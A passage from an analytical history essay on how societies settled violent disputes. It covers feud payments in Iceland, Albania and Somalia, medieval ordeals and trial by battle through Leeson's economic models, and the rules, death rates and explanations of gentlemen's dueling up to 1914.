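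A man could offer honor along with the money by granting self-judgment, which meant letting the other party name the price. The offer was a public compliment, and the man who received it was expected to return it by asking for little. Byock (1984), in *Dispute Resolution in the Sagas*, cites a case in which this went wrong. In about 1180 the wife of Páll Sölvason tried to gouge out one of Hvamm-Sturla's eyes and cut his face instead. Páll granted Sturla self-judgment, and Sturla asked for the equivalent of 240 cows, a price for the insult rather than the wound. In Kent the worst disfigurement of the face had cost 6 shillings, and killing a free man 100.

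Páll turned to Jón Loptsson, the most powerful chieftain in Iceland, who got the award reduced to 30 cows. Jón also gave Sturla presents and offered to bring up Sturla's son Snorri, who became the most famous writer of medieval Iceland. *Choosing the Avenger* quotes a saga on the Icelandic custom that a man who fosters another's son is considered the lesser of the two. Jón therefore seems to have made up for much of the reduction by honoring Sturla.

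Icelanders could also come to see moderation as honorable in itself. While Hafliði was still holding out against Þorgils, a priest named Ketil told him about once demanding full justice for his own injury and finding peace only by giving up the demand. Byock notes in *Viking Age Iceland* that Hafliði accepted arbitration soon afterward.

### Montenegro and Albania

Christopher Boehm's *Blood Revenge* (1984) reconstructs feuding among the tribes of Montenegro, which lasted until the middle of the nineteenth century. As in Iceland, arbitrators counted the dead and wounded on each side, canceled those that matched and put a price on the rest. The settlement could also include a ceremony in which the killer crawled toward the victim's family with the murder weapon hanging from his neck, and a relative of the dead man raised him to his feet and kissed him. The ceremony addressed the problem Miller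 describes, because it showed onlookers that the victim's family had not settled out of fear.

Boehm regards the feud as both a form of conflict and a way of managing it. Montenegrins knew that a killing would expose their relatives to revenge, so they had good reason to be careful, and both sides knew the steps for ending a feud. The Montenegrin state suppressed feuding in the 1850s, partly by executing avengers.

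People in the mountains of northern Albania followed the Kanun, a body of customary law that the Franciscan priest Shtjefën Gjeçovi wrote down in the early twentieth century. It exempted women from revenge and protected men inside their own homes. It also provided for a *besa*, a pledged truce during which the killer could move about safely, and for mediators and guarantors to arrange a reconciliation. Unlike the English laws, the Kanun valued every man's life equally.

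Albania's communist government suppressed the feuds, but they returned when it fell in the early 1990s, without many of their former restraints. Some avengers killed women or boys, and self-appointed mediators charged for their services. Because the rules of the feud protected people in their homes, men and boys from families that owed blood stayed indoors for years. Philip Alston, a United Nations investigator who visited in 2010, reported government figures that put feud killings at 45 in 1998 and one in 2009. Estimates of the number of families in hiding ranged from just over a hundred to well over a thousand. A low count of killings can therefore mean either that a feud has ended or that its targets have stopped going outside.

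The largest known wave of Albanian feud settlements involved no payment. In 1990, students and the folklorist Anton Çetta persuaded families in Kosovo to forgive about a thousand feuds, many before huge crowds, for the sake of unity against Serbian rule. A family that might have been ashamed to take money could gain respect by forgiving a killing for the nation.

### Camels, diya and the modern state

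Somalia has perhaps the best surviving example of payment backed by group revenge. A Somali man traditionally belongs to a group of a few hundred to a few thousand male relatives who have agreed to pay and receive compensation together. I. M. Lewis's *A Pastoral Democracy* (1961) describes these groups and gives the customary payment as 100 camels for killing a man and 50 for killing a woman. Elders from the two groups negotiate under *xeer*, Somali customary law. If the killer's group does not pay, the victim's relatives may kill any of its men.

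People kept making such payments after the central government collapsed in 1991, so the practice evidently doesn't require a national court system. But members of small minority clans have often been unable to collect from a powerful clan, because everyone knows they cannot retaliate. Some become clients of a stronger clan, which helps them in roughly the same way that selling her claim helps Friedman's widow.

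In Islamic law, the payment is called *diya*. In countries that apply this part of the law, such as Saudi Arabia and Pakistan, a murder victim's heirs can often choose between the killer's execution, payment and pardon. The family can still use the threat of death to bargain, but the state carries out any execution and relatives are not at risk.

### What made the killer pay

Gluckman and Boehm argue that the feud was itself a system of order, and Friedman holds a version of this view. On this view, killers paid because they feared revenge, and the killings that did take place kept that fear alive. Others argue that payment became dependable only when kings and courts compelled both sides to accept it, and that early tariffs such as Æthelberht's record what rulers hoped for, which is how Simpson reads them.

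The historian J. M. Wallace-Hadrill asked what made the Franks, who had a similar tariff, pay. In a passage quoted in *Choosing the Avenger*, he answered that they feared feud, not royal officials, then corrected himself and said they feared both.

That answer fits most of the evidence. Fear of revenge is enough to make two evenly matched families negotiate, as Somalia shows. But it does little for a weak family and can't limit a strong one's demands. Sturla had a good claim and plenty of armed followers, and a more powerful man had to reduce his price to something Páll would pay. Fear also doesn't settle when a feud is over. Someone has to declare it finished, and others have to be ready to turn against whoever reopens it. A king can do this, but so can a few leading chieftains or a council of elders, as long as people listen to them.

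It is hard to say how often payment ends a feud. Sigurðsson finds that Icelandic arbitration satisfied the parties in most cases. The Enga usually paid compensation for enemy deaths, at least in wars within a tribe. Both records come from communities where the two sides had to keep dealing with each other. Neither record shows how many of the settled quarrels would have led to more killing without payment.

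### Who bore the cost

Replacing revenge with fixed payments also requires deciding whose death is worth more. In seventh-century Wessex, a nobleman's wergild was 1,200 shillings and an ordinary free man's was 200. The same ratio applied to revenge. According to a legal tract published as the Kent Archaeological Society's *Concerning the Mercian Oath, early-11th-century*, the kin of a 1,200-shilling man had fully avenged him once they had killed six ordinary free men. Owning land raised a man's wergild. In the Kent Archaeological Society's *Laws of the Northumbrians, mid-10th century*, a free man with five hides of land (a hide was roughly enough to support a household) was worth 2,000 *thrymsas*, while a man who had a helmet, a mail coat and a gold-hilted sword but not that much land was worth 266.

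Fixed prices also favor rich killers. A fine of a hundred cows would ruin a farmer but might hardly affect a great landowner. In 2011 a Pakistani court released Raymond Davis, a CIA contractor who had shot two men dead in Lahore, after the men's families accepted more than two million dollars. Icelandic arbitrators could avoid this problem by fitting the fine to the case, but then they had to consider how much trouble each side could cause.

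Spreading the payment over many of the killer's relatives makes the victim's family more likely to receive it, but also makes it less of a deterrent to the killer. If 1,000 Somali men share a payment of 100 camels equally, the killer's part is a tenth of a camel. This creates moral hazard, though a group that has paid twice for the same man may lose patience with him. Medieval Icelandic law even left the killer out of the schedule of payments. Each of his relatives, as far out as fourth cousins, owed a share to the corresponding relative of the victim. Miller assumes that the relatives made sure the killer contributed.

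Settlements burdened some people who had no say in them. Somali families have at times given a girl in marriage to the victim's side so that children would tie the two groups together. Edmund's law spared a killer's relatives in England if they disowned him. But a killer could hardly raise a payment as large as a hundred cows without his relatives' help, so protecting them made the victim's family less likely to be paid.

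## Ordeals and trial by battle in medieval law

Families could settle a feud by payment only if they agreed on who had done what. When the accused denied the accusation and no reliable witness came forward, medieval courts often left the question to God. In an ordeal, the accused underwent a dangerous test alone, while in trial by battle the two sides or their champions fought before a judge. Both procedures settled the dispute officially, so the loser had to defy a court to reopen it.

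### Hot iron and water

Ordeals flourished in Europe from the ninth to the thirteenth century. Courts used them mainly for serious crimes, when they could not decide the case from witnesses or oaths. Under an English law of 928, the accused carried a glowing iron nine feet, measured by his own feet. A priest wrapped and sealed the hand, then unwrapped it on the third day. If the hand was clean, the accused was declared innocent. In the hot-water ordeal, the accused reached into a boiling cauldron for a stone or a ring, and the priest inspected the arm in the same way.

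In the cold-water ordeal, helpers lowered the accused, tied up, into a pool that a priest had blessed. People took sinking as a sign of innocence and floating as a sign of guilt, because they believed the holy water rejected liars.

The economist Peter Leeson argues in *Ordeals* (2012) that ordeals sorted the guilty from the innocent quite accurately. Suppose a farmer accuses a neighbor of stealing an ox, and the neighbor believes that God decides ordeals. If he is guilty, he expects a burned hand followed by the full punishment, so he would rather confess or pay the farmer to drop the charge. If he is innocent, he expects God to protect him, so he agrees to the test. The priest can then infer that anyone willing to carry the hot iron is innocent, and make sure it does little harm.

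Priests had plenty of opportunity to influence the result. English instructions left the priest alone with the accused after the fire was brought in. Spectators later stood along the walls of the church. The iron lay on dying coals until the last prayer, which the priest could draw out. He sprinkled the accused's hand with holy water before the ordeal and decided afterward whether it was clean.

However, doubters would notice if everybody passed. Suppose the accused loses 100 if convicted and 40 if he confesses, and sees a one in five chance that God really decides the result. If the priest passes everyone, a guilty man expects to lose only 20 by taking the test, so he takes it. If the priest fails a share *f* of those who come forward, a guilty man expects to lose 20 + 80*f* and an innocent man 80*f*. The guilty stay away and the innocent still come as long as *f* is between a quarter and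 a half. Stronger belief lets the priest fail fewer people, and once the accused puts the chance above two in five, the priest need not fail anyone.

### What the Hungarian register shows

The best evidence comes from Várad in Hungary, now Oradea in Romania, where clerics kept a register of cases between 1208 and 1235. Leeson cites 308 cases that involved the hot iron. The parties settled 75 of them and the accuser withdrew in another 25. Of the 208 people who completed the test, 130 (62.5 percent) passed. In English royal records from 1194 to 1219, historians have found results for 19 people, 17 of whom passed.

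The Várad clerics probably did go easy on people, since it is hard to see how so many could otherwise have carried red-hot iron without a serious burn. The English figures are weaker evidence that priests rigged the tests, because 16 of the 19 took the cold-water test, which a lean man has about an 80 percent chance of passing without help. English judges sent nearly all men to the water and all women, who float more easily, to the iron. That looks like leniency, but judges could have arranged it without priests rigging a test.

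The Várad numbers are less exact than they look. Makó Lupescu (1999), in *The Trial by Hot Iron Ceremony*, counts 345 hot-iron cases among the register's 389 entries, 37 more than Leeson does. Lysý, Múcska and Rošková (2024) report in *Regestrum Varadinense seu Ritus explorandae veritatis* that the manuscript has disappeared, that the text survives only in a 1550 printing, and that only ten entries give a year.

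The 78 failures are also a problem for the theory. If only innocent people took the test, the ordeal condemned more than a third of the innocent people who trusted it. One of them would be Mizla, who was burned carrying the iron for herself and another woman after a man accused them of hiding his maid. If some guilty people took the test too, the choice to take it separated the innocent from the guilty much less reliably than Leeson suggests.

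People may have settled for reasons other than fear of God. Makó Lupescu points out that the church charged a substantial fee for the hot iron and that arbitrators worked to keep people out of court. Sometimes the accuser gave way. In 1220 a man named Zauida dropped his claim to an ox when the accused, Saden, stood ready to carry the iron. Zauida said he had mistaken the animal for his own.

### The historians' replies

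In *Just one long ordeal?* (History News Network, 2010), the medievalist Jonathan Jarrett rejects most of Leeson's account. He asks why a guilty man who was sure he would fail would let the case get as far as an ordeal. He also thinks the theory requires devout defendants and cynical priests. This second objection fails because Leeson allows that a priest who cooled the iron might see himself as carrying out God's judgment.

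Jarrett's evidence is harder to answer. In 988 a Catalan monastery accused a man named Sentemir of having his brother's will burned to keep a bequest from the monks. Sentemir himself offered to put his hand in the cauldron, claiming to know incantations that would protect it. The water burned him and he confessed. He was a guilty man who volunteered, as Leeson's theory says he should not have. (The abbot of the monastery sat on the court, so Sentemir could hardly have counted on a sympathetic priest.)

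Jarrett relies most on Stephen White, a historian of disputes in eleventh-century France. White found that people proposed ordeals more often than they went through with them, and that the side proposing one often backed out later. Proposing an ordeal was a negotiating move that put pressure on the other side, gained time and made everyone reconsider a compromise. In Jarrett's view, the courts wanted peace more than a correct verdict, because a correct verdict was of little use to a judge who could not enforce it. This account seems to fit the French cases better than Leeson's, but Leeson's explains more at Várad, where most cases did proceed to the ordeal of hot iron.

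### The Church withdraws

By the twelfth century, senior churchmen were asking where the Bible authorized the ordeal of hot iron, and whether a priest who demanded a miracle was tempting God. In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council forbade priests to bless the iron or the water. Baldwin (1961) notes that it did not expressly forbid secular courts to continue without priests. Most courts gave up ordeals anyway, evidently because people would not believe in one without a priest. Denmark abandoned ordeals in 1216, England in 1219 and Scotland in 1230. They lasted longer where priests ignored the ban, as in Várad, where clerics were still heating iron in 1234.

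The council also renewed the Church's condemnation of judicial duels, with far less effect. In *Dangerous undertakings*, a study of trial by combat in the Burgundian Netherlands, ter Mors (2015) uses a distinction from German scholarship that helps to explain why. A duel can be a means of proof, which shows who is in the right, or merely a means of decision, which ends the quarrel. A burned hand can't settle a dispute once people stop seeing God's verdict in it, but a duel still can because it produces a winner.

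### An English land case

The Normans brought trial by battle to England after 1066, and until 1179 it was the main way for courts to decide who had the better right to a piece of land. Some of the surviving detail comes from later cases, but Leeson (2011), in *Trial by Battle*, argues that the basic form changed little. It went as follows:

1. The claimant bought a writ of right, a royal order that made the landholder, called the tenant, answer in court. The claimant needed a plausible case and a witness, and the land had to be worth at least 50 pence.
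2. The claimant offered to prove his right by the body of his champion, and the tenant denied it by the body of another. In a case of 1198, Matthew, the son of William, claimed a wood at Ellenthorpe through his man Utling, and the tenants answered through Hugh of Floketon.
3. If the judge could not tell who was right, he ordered a battle. Each champion handed him a glove with a penny in every finger, and he named a day.
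4. On that day the champions swore that their side's cause was just and that they carried no charms.
5. They fought with short clubs, sometimes tipped with horn, and small shields. The claimant's champion had to kill his opponent or make him cry "craven," the word of surrender. The tenant's champion could win in either of those ways, or by still being on his feet when the stars came out.
6. The court gave the land to the winner's side. The losing champion paid a fine of three pounds for perjury and could never again testify for anyone else.

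The nightfall rule gave some protection to whoever already held the land. A claimant's champion was supposed to be a witness, or to have heard the truth from his dying father, but many were professionals, and the courts ignored this. Parliament dropped the requirement in 1275. A year later, according to British History Online, the bishop of Hereford agreed to pay a champion, Thomas de Bruges, 6 shillings and 8 pence a year, apparently as a retainer.

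These champions had a great advantage over the champions of armies because the court ordered the local sheriff to put the winner in possession of the land. To get it back, the loser would have had to fight the king as well as a neighbor.

### Battles that never took place

The historian M. J. Russell found 598 English cases between 1200 and 1250 that mention trial by battle. The sides formally pledged to fight in 226 of them and fought in 123, about one in five of all the cases. Russell knew of only one champion who died in a land case.

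Many of the other cases ended in a deal. Under Henry II, Godfrey and Juliana de Shobnall settled after their champions had entered the arena. Juliana took an acre at once and 20 shillings, and Godfrey kept the rest of the land until his death, when it would go to her. Another pair of champions fought until both sat down exhausted and neither dared attack. Their employers, a prior and a knight named Edward, then agreed that Edward would keep the land for a yearly rent of 19 shillings. The prior did not know that Edward's champion had been blinded in the fight. When a deal came at the last minute, the judges might have the champions exchange a blow or two so that the crowd wouldn't be disappointed.

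In these cases each side preferred a guaranteed share to a gamble, and could judge its chances in battle by looking at the opposing champion. The settlement was the substitute for fighting here, since the battle itself would have been a full fight.

Russell's figures can't give an exact settlement rate for land disputes, though. They mix criminal and civil cases, and of the fights he could classify, 82 were criminal and 38 civil. Some battles never took place because a party died or failed to appear, and the records of others are lost. Russell thought that with fuller records the share of cases that avoided a fight would be between two-thirds and three-quarters, rather than nearly 80 percent. Sides that had pledged to fight did so more than half the time.

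### Battle as an auction

In Norman England, a landholder who wanted to sell usually needed the consent of his lord and his heirs, so if a court gave land to the wrong person, the rightful owner could not easily buy it back. Leeson argues that a judge who could not find the true owner therefore did best to give the land to whichever side valued it more, and that trial by battle identified that side because it would pay more for a champion.

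He models the battle as an all-pay auction, one in which the losing bidder pays too. Suppose the claimant values the land at 100 and spends *d*, and the tenant values it at 60 and spends *t*. The claimant wins with probability *d*/(*d* + *t*). Each side keeps spending until one more unit of money adds just one unit to its expected winnings, which gives two conditions:

- For the claimant, 100*t*/(*d* + *t*)² = 1.
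- For the tenant, 60*d*/(*d* + *t*)² = 1.

Together they imply that the two sides spend in proportion to their valuations. The claimant spends 23.4 and the tenant 14.1, and the claimant wins 62.5 percent of the time. In the other 37.5 percent of cases the land goes to the person who values it less, a loss of 40 each time, or 15 on average over all cases.

In an ordinary auction the tenant would bid up to 60, so the claimant would always win but would pay about 60. Leeson treats these payments as a measure of harm, because whoever receives them has a reason to stir up false disputes. If the king or the judges kept the winning bid, they would profit from every doubtful claim they let through. The harm from battle is 37.5 + 15 = 52.5, against 60 for the auction. Battle does less harm than the auction whenever the lower valuation is more than half the higher one.

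| Method | Payments | Average loss from misallocation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial by battle | 37.5 | 15 | 52.5 |
| Ordinary auction | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Drawing lots | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The last row is not Leeson's, and it is a problem for his argument. Drawing lots would give the land to the wrong person half the time, but nobody would have to pay a champion. Lots would create moral hazard, since anyone with a plausible story would have an even chance of a free farm, but battle also invites false claims. If both sides value the land at 60, each spends 15 on champions and a false claimant can expect to gain 15, whereas he would gain nothing in an ordinary auction. Courts had to rely on the writ and the witness to keep such people out, and Leeson admits that these worked very imperfectly.

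### Testing the auction model

There was a market in champions. In the thirteenth century the abbot of Glastonbury promised Henry of Fernberg £20, while John of Smerill was to get £8 if he won. Some champions changed sides for better pay. In a dispute with another abbot over fishing rights, the abbot of Meaux hired seven champions so that his rival would be left with a second-rate one.

An abbot could do that because he was rich. The model is weakest here, because it treats willingness to pay as a measure of how much each side values the land. Suppose the claimant still values it at 100 but can raise only 5. The tenant's best reply is to spend about 12, and the claimant's chance of winning falls from 62.5 to 29 percent. A coin toss would then be more likely than battle to give the land to the person who values it more.

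Leeson replies that a poor claimant might borrow, that a lord might help a productive tenant, and that courts seem to have barred battle between people of widely different status. He concedes that nobody knows whether medieval lenders financed champions. The bar on unequal battles probably helped poor claimants more than loans or lords did, but two men of the same rank could still have very different amounts of cash.

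Criminal cases are another problem for the auction explanation. Dorn and Brammer explain in *Judicial Combat* that a man who privately accused another of a felony had to fight in person. Nobody could bid for a better champion, and there was no land to allocate, but English courts still used battle in these cases. Any auction-like effects battle had in land disputes therefore can't be the general reason courts used it.

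Leeson's explanation of the decline of trial by battle is more plausible, but hard to distinguish from a simpler one. From 1179 a tenant could choose a jury of twelve knights, the grand assize, instead of battle, and most did. Leeson attributes the reform to land becoming easier to sell, which made a mistaken award matter less. Restrictions on selling did weaken between about 1175 and 1200, but tenants may simply have preferred a decision by neighbors who knew something about the land to fighting. Russell's cases also come from after the reform, when tenants who disliked battle could choose a jury, so they are weak evidence of how often people fought before 1179.

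Parliament abolished trial by battle only in 1819, after the case of Abraham Thornton. A jury had acquitted him of murdering Mary Ashford, but her brother brought a second prosecution, and Thornton demanded trial by battle. The brother, who was younger and much smaller, declined to fight, and Thornton went free.

### Holmgang

Thornton used his strength to escape an accusation, but the Norse holmgang, a duel whose name means "going to an island," reportedly let strong men take other people's property. Under the rules in *Egil's Saga*, a challenger who won received whatever he had demanded. If he lost, he could buy his release, and if he died, his killer took his possessions. In other sagas, the men fought inside a marked square with three shields each, and a payment in silver ended the fight once blood had flowed.

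In an English land case, the court asked for a witness before it ordered a battle, but in the sagas a skilled fighter could challenge a farmer for his land or his daughter without any prior right to either. A farmer who refused faced disgrace as well as the loss. Suppose such a fighter wins nine times in ten and the farm is worth 100. Fighting is worth at most 10 to the farmer, so he might hand over most of the farm's value to avoid it. The fighter could therefore make a living from threats and seldom have to fight.

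*Egil's Saga* gives the example of Ljot the Pale, who had killed several farmers after challenging them for their land. When he demanded a young woman from her family, the poet and warrior Egil, who was staying with them, took her brother's place and killed Ljot. Most families had no such guest, and holmgang had no open market in champions like the one in England, where a weak man with some money could hire a strong man to fight for him.

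According to the sagas, Icelanders abolished holmgang at their general assembly in about 1006, and Earl Eirik banned it in Norway around 1014 and outlawed the berserks, violent warriors who had abused it. These accounts date from two centuries or more after the events, and the bullying berserk whom the hero defeats is a stock villain, so we don't know how many farms really changed hands through such duels. After the ban, an Icelander who wanted his neighbor's farm needed either a claim that a court or an arbitrator would accept or enough armed men to take the farm by force.

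## Dueling codes among elites, 1500 to 1914

A duel of honor was a prearranged fight over an insult between two upper-class men, with matched weapons and agreed rules. Unlike trial by battle, it was usually illegal, no judge presided, and the winner took nothing from the loser. Vahabi and Hassani Mahmooei (2012), in *Dueling for Honor and Identity Economics*, trace its spread from Italy to France, where it flourished in the sixteenth century, then to England in about 1590 and to Germany.

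Each man staked his reputation for courage, which he would lose if he refused to fight. Standing his ground was enough to keep it, whether or not he hit anybody, so both duelists could leave with their reputations intact. This made the compliance condition much easier to meet than in champion combat, where the losing side might have to give up a province.

### An affair of honor

Gentlemen from five Irish counties drew up the best-known English-language dueling code at Clonmel in 1777. According to PBS's *Code Duello*, duelists in England and continental Europe generally followed it too, with slight variations.

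An affair of honor began with an insult, and the man who gave the first offense owed the first apology, even if the reply was worse. In an example from the code in *The Twenty-Six Commandments*, A calls B impertinent and B calls A a liar. A has to apologize first, and B can then explain away his retort once they have exchanged a shot. If they would rather fight on, neither can explain himself until each has fired twice. Words alone could not make up for a blow, and a code of 1829 quoted in Regency History's *Duels* required the offender to offer a whip or switch along with his apology.

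If no apology came, the insulted man sent a challenge through a friend, who acted as his second. The other man also named a second, and the two seconds looked for wording that both men could accept. If they failed, the challenged man usually chose the weapons and the ground. The seconds agreed on the time and the signal for firing, measured the distance and loaded the pistols. After each exchange of fire, they tried again to make peace.

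The Duke of Wellington fought a duel in March 1829, when he was prime minister and pushing a bill through Parliament to let Catholics hold office. The Earl of Winchilsea accused him in a published letter of scheming to bring Catholicism into every department of the state. Winchilsea would not retract, so Wellington challenged him, and they met on Battersea Fields. Country Life reports that the duke fired first and aimed wide, and that the earl then fired at the sky. Winchilsea's second produced a written apology he had brought with him. Wellington objected that it did not contain the word "apology," and the dispute ended when the second added it.

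Winchilsea apologized only after he had stood in front of a loaded pistol, though nothing else had changed since he refused. Shoemaker (2002), in *The taming of the duel*, a study of London between 1660 and 1800, finds that many duelists would not apologize until their opponent had fired at them, because an earlier apology might look like fear. The politician John Wilkes refused to tell Lord Talbot whether he had written an attack on Talbot. After they exchanged shots, Wilkes immediately admitted that he had, and Talbot praised his courage.

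### What made duels safer

In early duels, the companions each man brought, known as seconds, sometimes fought too. When the Duke of Buckingham fought Lord Shrewsbury in 1668, each had two seconds. All six men were wounded and two died. A century later, the seconds' job was to prevent the fight or stop it early, and some secretly loaded the pistols with too little powder or no ball.

Duelists in London switched from swords to pistols during the eighteenth century, which made duels much less deadly. In Shoemaker's sample, more than a fifth of the men who fought with swords died and another quarter were wounded. Those who fought with pistols were about a third as likely to die.

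One reason was the delay before a pistol duel. Early in the period gentlemen wore swords every day and could draw them in the middle of a quarrel. Few carried a pair of pistols, so men who duelled with pistols usually fought the next morning, when they were sober and their friends had had time to intervene. John Lyde Wilson, a former governor of South Carolina, built delay into *The Code of Honor* (1838), which opens with two chapters on how each man should behave before anyone sends a challenge.

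Another reason was that duelists were not supposed to aim carefully. They kept their pistols pointed at the ground until just before firing, and often had to watch for a dropped handkerchief instead of watching their opponent. Samuel Stanton, an army lieutenant who wrote on dueling, estimated that even a poor marksman had a five-to-one chance of hitting his opponent if he could take his time. Convention also ruled out rifled barrels, which make a bullet fly straighter, and discouraged sights. In the American South, duelists kept using old flintlock pistols, and a misfire counted as a shot.

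Pistol duelists also began to stand farther apart. In a London duel of 1711, the two men walked toward each other and fired from four yards or less. Later writers recommended ten or twelve paces. In 72 of the 78 London pistol duels for which Shoemaker has a record of the shots, the men fired no more than twice each. Sword duels became safer when fencers began to stop at first blood or once one man had lost his weapon.

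Other rules were meant to keep duels from becoming too safe. The Irish code forbade firing into the air, on the grounds that a man with no real grievance should not have sent a challenge and a man in the wrong should have apologized before he arrived. Duelists often ignored this rule, as Winchilsea did when he fired at the sky.

Men who refused to duel faced public disgrace. In America the challenger could "post" them, or publicly declare them cowards. After Congressman John Randolph turned down James Wilkinson's challenge, Wilkinson put up notices all over Washington calling him a "poltroon, and coward." British officers stopped speaking to colleagues who would not fight. *Killing with Courtesy* (2008), a study of English duelists, cites a Captain Bulkley, who in 1785 asked for an official inquiry into another officer's behavior. His fellow officers shunned him until he fought the man instead.

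Duelists took the ritual seriously even when it carried little danger. *Killing with Courtesy* also cites an Italian tally of 3,918 duels between 1879 and 1899 that caused only 20 deaths, or about one for every 400 men who fought. Mark Twain joked that French duels were dangerous because they took place outdoors, where the combatants might catch cold. Thousands of men in Italy and France kept fighting duels anyway.

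### How deadly were they?

The most quoted figures on British duels come from James Gilchrist, who collected reports of duels from 1760 to 1821. Regency History reprints his totals. In 172 duels, 69 men died and 96 were wounded. Both men died in three of the duels, so 66 duels, or 38 percent, ended in at least one death. The often repeated figure of 91 fatal duels out of 172 does not fit these totals. The duels led to only 18 trials. Courts convicted three men of murder and seven of manslaughter, and two were executed.

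Duels were almost certainly less deadly than this, because deaths were harder to hide than harmless exchanges of shots. In Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*, Colonel Brandon says that he and Willoughby came back unhurt, "and the meeting, therefore, never got abroad." If Gilchrist found every fatal duel but only a quarter of the others, there were about 490 duels, of which 13 percent were fatal.

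Broader counts give lower death rates. Britain had about 1,000 pistol duels between 1785 and 1845, according to Country Life, and roughly one in five ended in a death. In *Mend it, don't end it*, Ahn, Sandford and Shea (2010) identified 41 United States senators who had faced an opponent's fire in a duel. Three of them, or 7 percent, died, which is close to an 1836 estimate that one duelist in 14 died.

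| Place and period | Duels with a death |
|---|---|
| Britain, 1760–1821 (Gilchrist) | 38% |
| Britain, 1785–1845 (pistols only) | about 20% |
| Germany, late 19th century | about 20% |
| France, 1870s | about 6% |
| France, 1880–1914 | under 2% |
| Italy, 1879–1899 | about 0.5% |

The French and German figures are from Vahabi and Hassani Mahmooei. Much of the difference between the two countries came from the choice of weapon. In the 1880s, 89 percent of French duels used the épée, a thrusting sword, and usually ended at first blood. About three-quarters of German duels used pistols at close range, often with several exchanges of fire.

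### Why gentlemen fought

The legal scholar Eric Posner argued in 1996 that dueling codes could keep quarrels from becoming feuds. If two men settled a quarrel in a fair fight before witnesses, their relatives and followers had less reason to continue it. The codes would have been most useful where central government was weak. Posner also considered another explanation, that aristocrats preserved dueling to exclude commoners, who could not afford years of fencing lessons. But that does not explain why English gentlemen adopted pistols, which a beginner could learn to fire quickly.

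Allen and Reed (2006), in *The Duel of Honor*, explain the duel as a test of social capital, by which they mean a man's investment in the ties and good name that made him trustworthy. Governments at the time filled high posts through patronage, and patrons needed to know which men had made this investment but could not observe it directly. Only a man with a great deal of social capital would risk his life to stay in good society.

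Suppose that any man would lose 1,000 units by dying, and that exclusion from society would mean a loss of 100 for a well-connected man and 10 for a hanger-on. If a duel carries a 5 percent risk of death, the expected loss from fighting is 50, so the well-connected man accepts a challenge and the hanger-on refuses. Both would fight if the risk were below 1 percent, and neither would if it were above 10 percent, so the test distinguishes the two men only when the risk is between those limits.

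The test also works only if the risk is about the same for everyone. A hanger-on skilled enough with a sword to face a risk of only half a percent would pass. This gives duelists a reason to prefer inaccurate pistols and forbid careful aim. If the purpose of a duel was to test the men, that would also explain why they fought over trifles, since any quarrel could provide the occasion.

The third type of explanation is based on honor. Samuel Johnson, in a passage quoted in The National Archives' *How to win a duel*, argued that a duelist fights in self-defense, "to avert the stigma of the world," because society will drive him out if he puts up with an insult. Vahabi and Hassani Mahmooei add that men fought to assure themselves and others that they belonged to a certain group. They expect this motive to matter most to people whose position is uncertain, such as poor nobles in the seventeenth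 century and middle-class Frenchmen and Germans in the nineteenth.

| Explanation | Who should duel | Why skill should not decide | When dueling should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing feuds | Men with kin or followers who might join in | The loser's side has to see the fight as fair | When the state can keep the peace |
| Screening | Men who depend on patronage | Everyone must face a similar risk | When merit replaces patronage |
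| Honor and identity | Members of a group that prizes courage, and men who want to join it | A skilled man proves less courage by fighting | When the group no longer admires duelists |

None of these explanations fits every country. England had courts and a strong government long before its gentlemen stopped dueling, which is a problem for the feud explanation. Vahabi and Hassani Mahmooei object to the screening model because dueling flourished in France and Germany at the end of the nineteenth century, when both had professional civil services. The screening model also fits England poorly. Dueling died out there in the 1840s, but Britain held its first competitive civil service examinations only in 1855 and let army officers buy their commissions until 1871.

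The honor account fits more of the cases, partly because it predicts less. Supporters of the account can explain why dueling lasted by saying that people still admired it, and why it ended by saying that they no longer did. But the account also explains some behavior that the other two do not. Lord Camelford, who was fatally wounded in a duel with a Captain Best, had refused every attempt to reconcile them because he believed that Best was the finest shot in England and feared that any concession to such a man would look like cowardice.

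### Fewer feuds, or more fights over trifles?

The case that dueling replaced something worse is strongest for the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries, when many nobles still had armed followers. A duel put far fewer people at risk than a private war between two lords, in which servants and tenants also fought and either side might use an ambush or superior numbers.

French duels were most common during civil wars and under weak kings, so dueling did not obviously replace the larger violence. About 8,000 people died in duels between 1562 and 1598, according to estimates based on scattered reports. It is unclear whether France would have lost more or fewer men without dueling.

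Evidence from individual quarrels is also mixed. All About History quotes an account of Edward Morgan, who tried to stab Sir John Egerton and his son in church in 1606, challenged them in 1608 and killed the son in a duel in 1610. The duel was the climax of their quarrel, and the possibility of a duel had not kept it peaceful. In the late eighteenth century, a Colonel McCarthy publicly claimed to have seen a lieutenant working as a servant. The two went to court, fought a duel, brawled and then went back to court at least twice. Shoemaker judges that the duel only made things worse, though it had broken the accepted rules.

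Evidence that men fought over very little is easier to find. George Wharton and James Stewart killed each other in 1609 over a game of cards. In 1805 British officers exchanged shots over billiards and over winning lottery numbers. John Rowan, a future American senator, killed a doctor after a drunken argument about which of them knew the dead languages better. Two London attorneys who were friends fought over a few rude words because each was afraid of what people would say if he did not.

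These cases show that the code pushed some men into fights they did not want, but not that safer duels led to more duels, which is what moral hazard would mean here. The London figures are suggestive evidence that they did. Corfield's *Controlling Street Violence & Learning from the Demise of Duelling* cites 236 known duels in the London area between 1660 and 1830, with about 4.5 a year between 1776 and 1800, when pistols had become standard, and less than one a year in the rest of the period. A fivefold rise in duels would still increase total deaths if the risk of death in each duel fell to a third of its earlier level.

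But much of that rise may reflect the growth of newspapers. Other things also changed, including the number of army officers, who had to fight when challenged. Shoemaker thinks lower death rates arguably helped dueling flourish. That seems likely, but we cannot tell from the records how many extra duels resulted.

The threat of a duel might also have prevented quarrels by making people careful about what they said. Ahn and colleagues built a model in which two politicians compete for office and can either moderate their views or libel each other. A challenge to a duel reduces the damage from a libel. At the right risk of death, the threat of a duel is enough to deter libel, so no duels take place. The economists conclude that a government should never ban dueling outright if it can control how deadly duels are.

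American politicians evidently did not reach this ideal, since newspaper insults led to many real duels. Fifty-four senators are known to have taken part in affairs of honor, about a fifth of all senators from states that tolerated dueling. The threat of a duel may still have restrained others, but the model does not measure how many.

### How dueling ended

England's last recorded duel took place in 1852. Dueling had been illegal for centuries, but judges and juries had rarely enforced the law. By the late eighteenth century, gentlemen who felt insulted were increasingly suing or writing to the newspapers instead. Historians including Donna Andrew and James Kelly attribute the decline of dueling to the growing middle class, which rejected the aristocratic idea of honor. Shoemaker found few middle-class men among London's duelists and puts more weight on gentlemen's own growing admiration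 for self-control.

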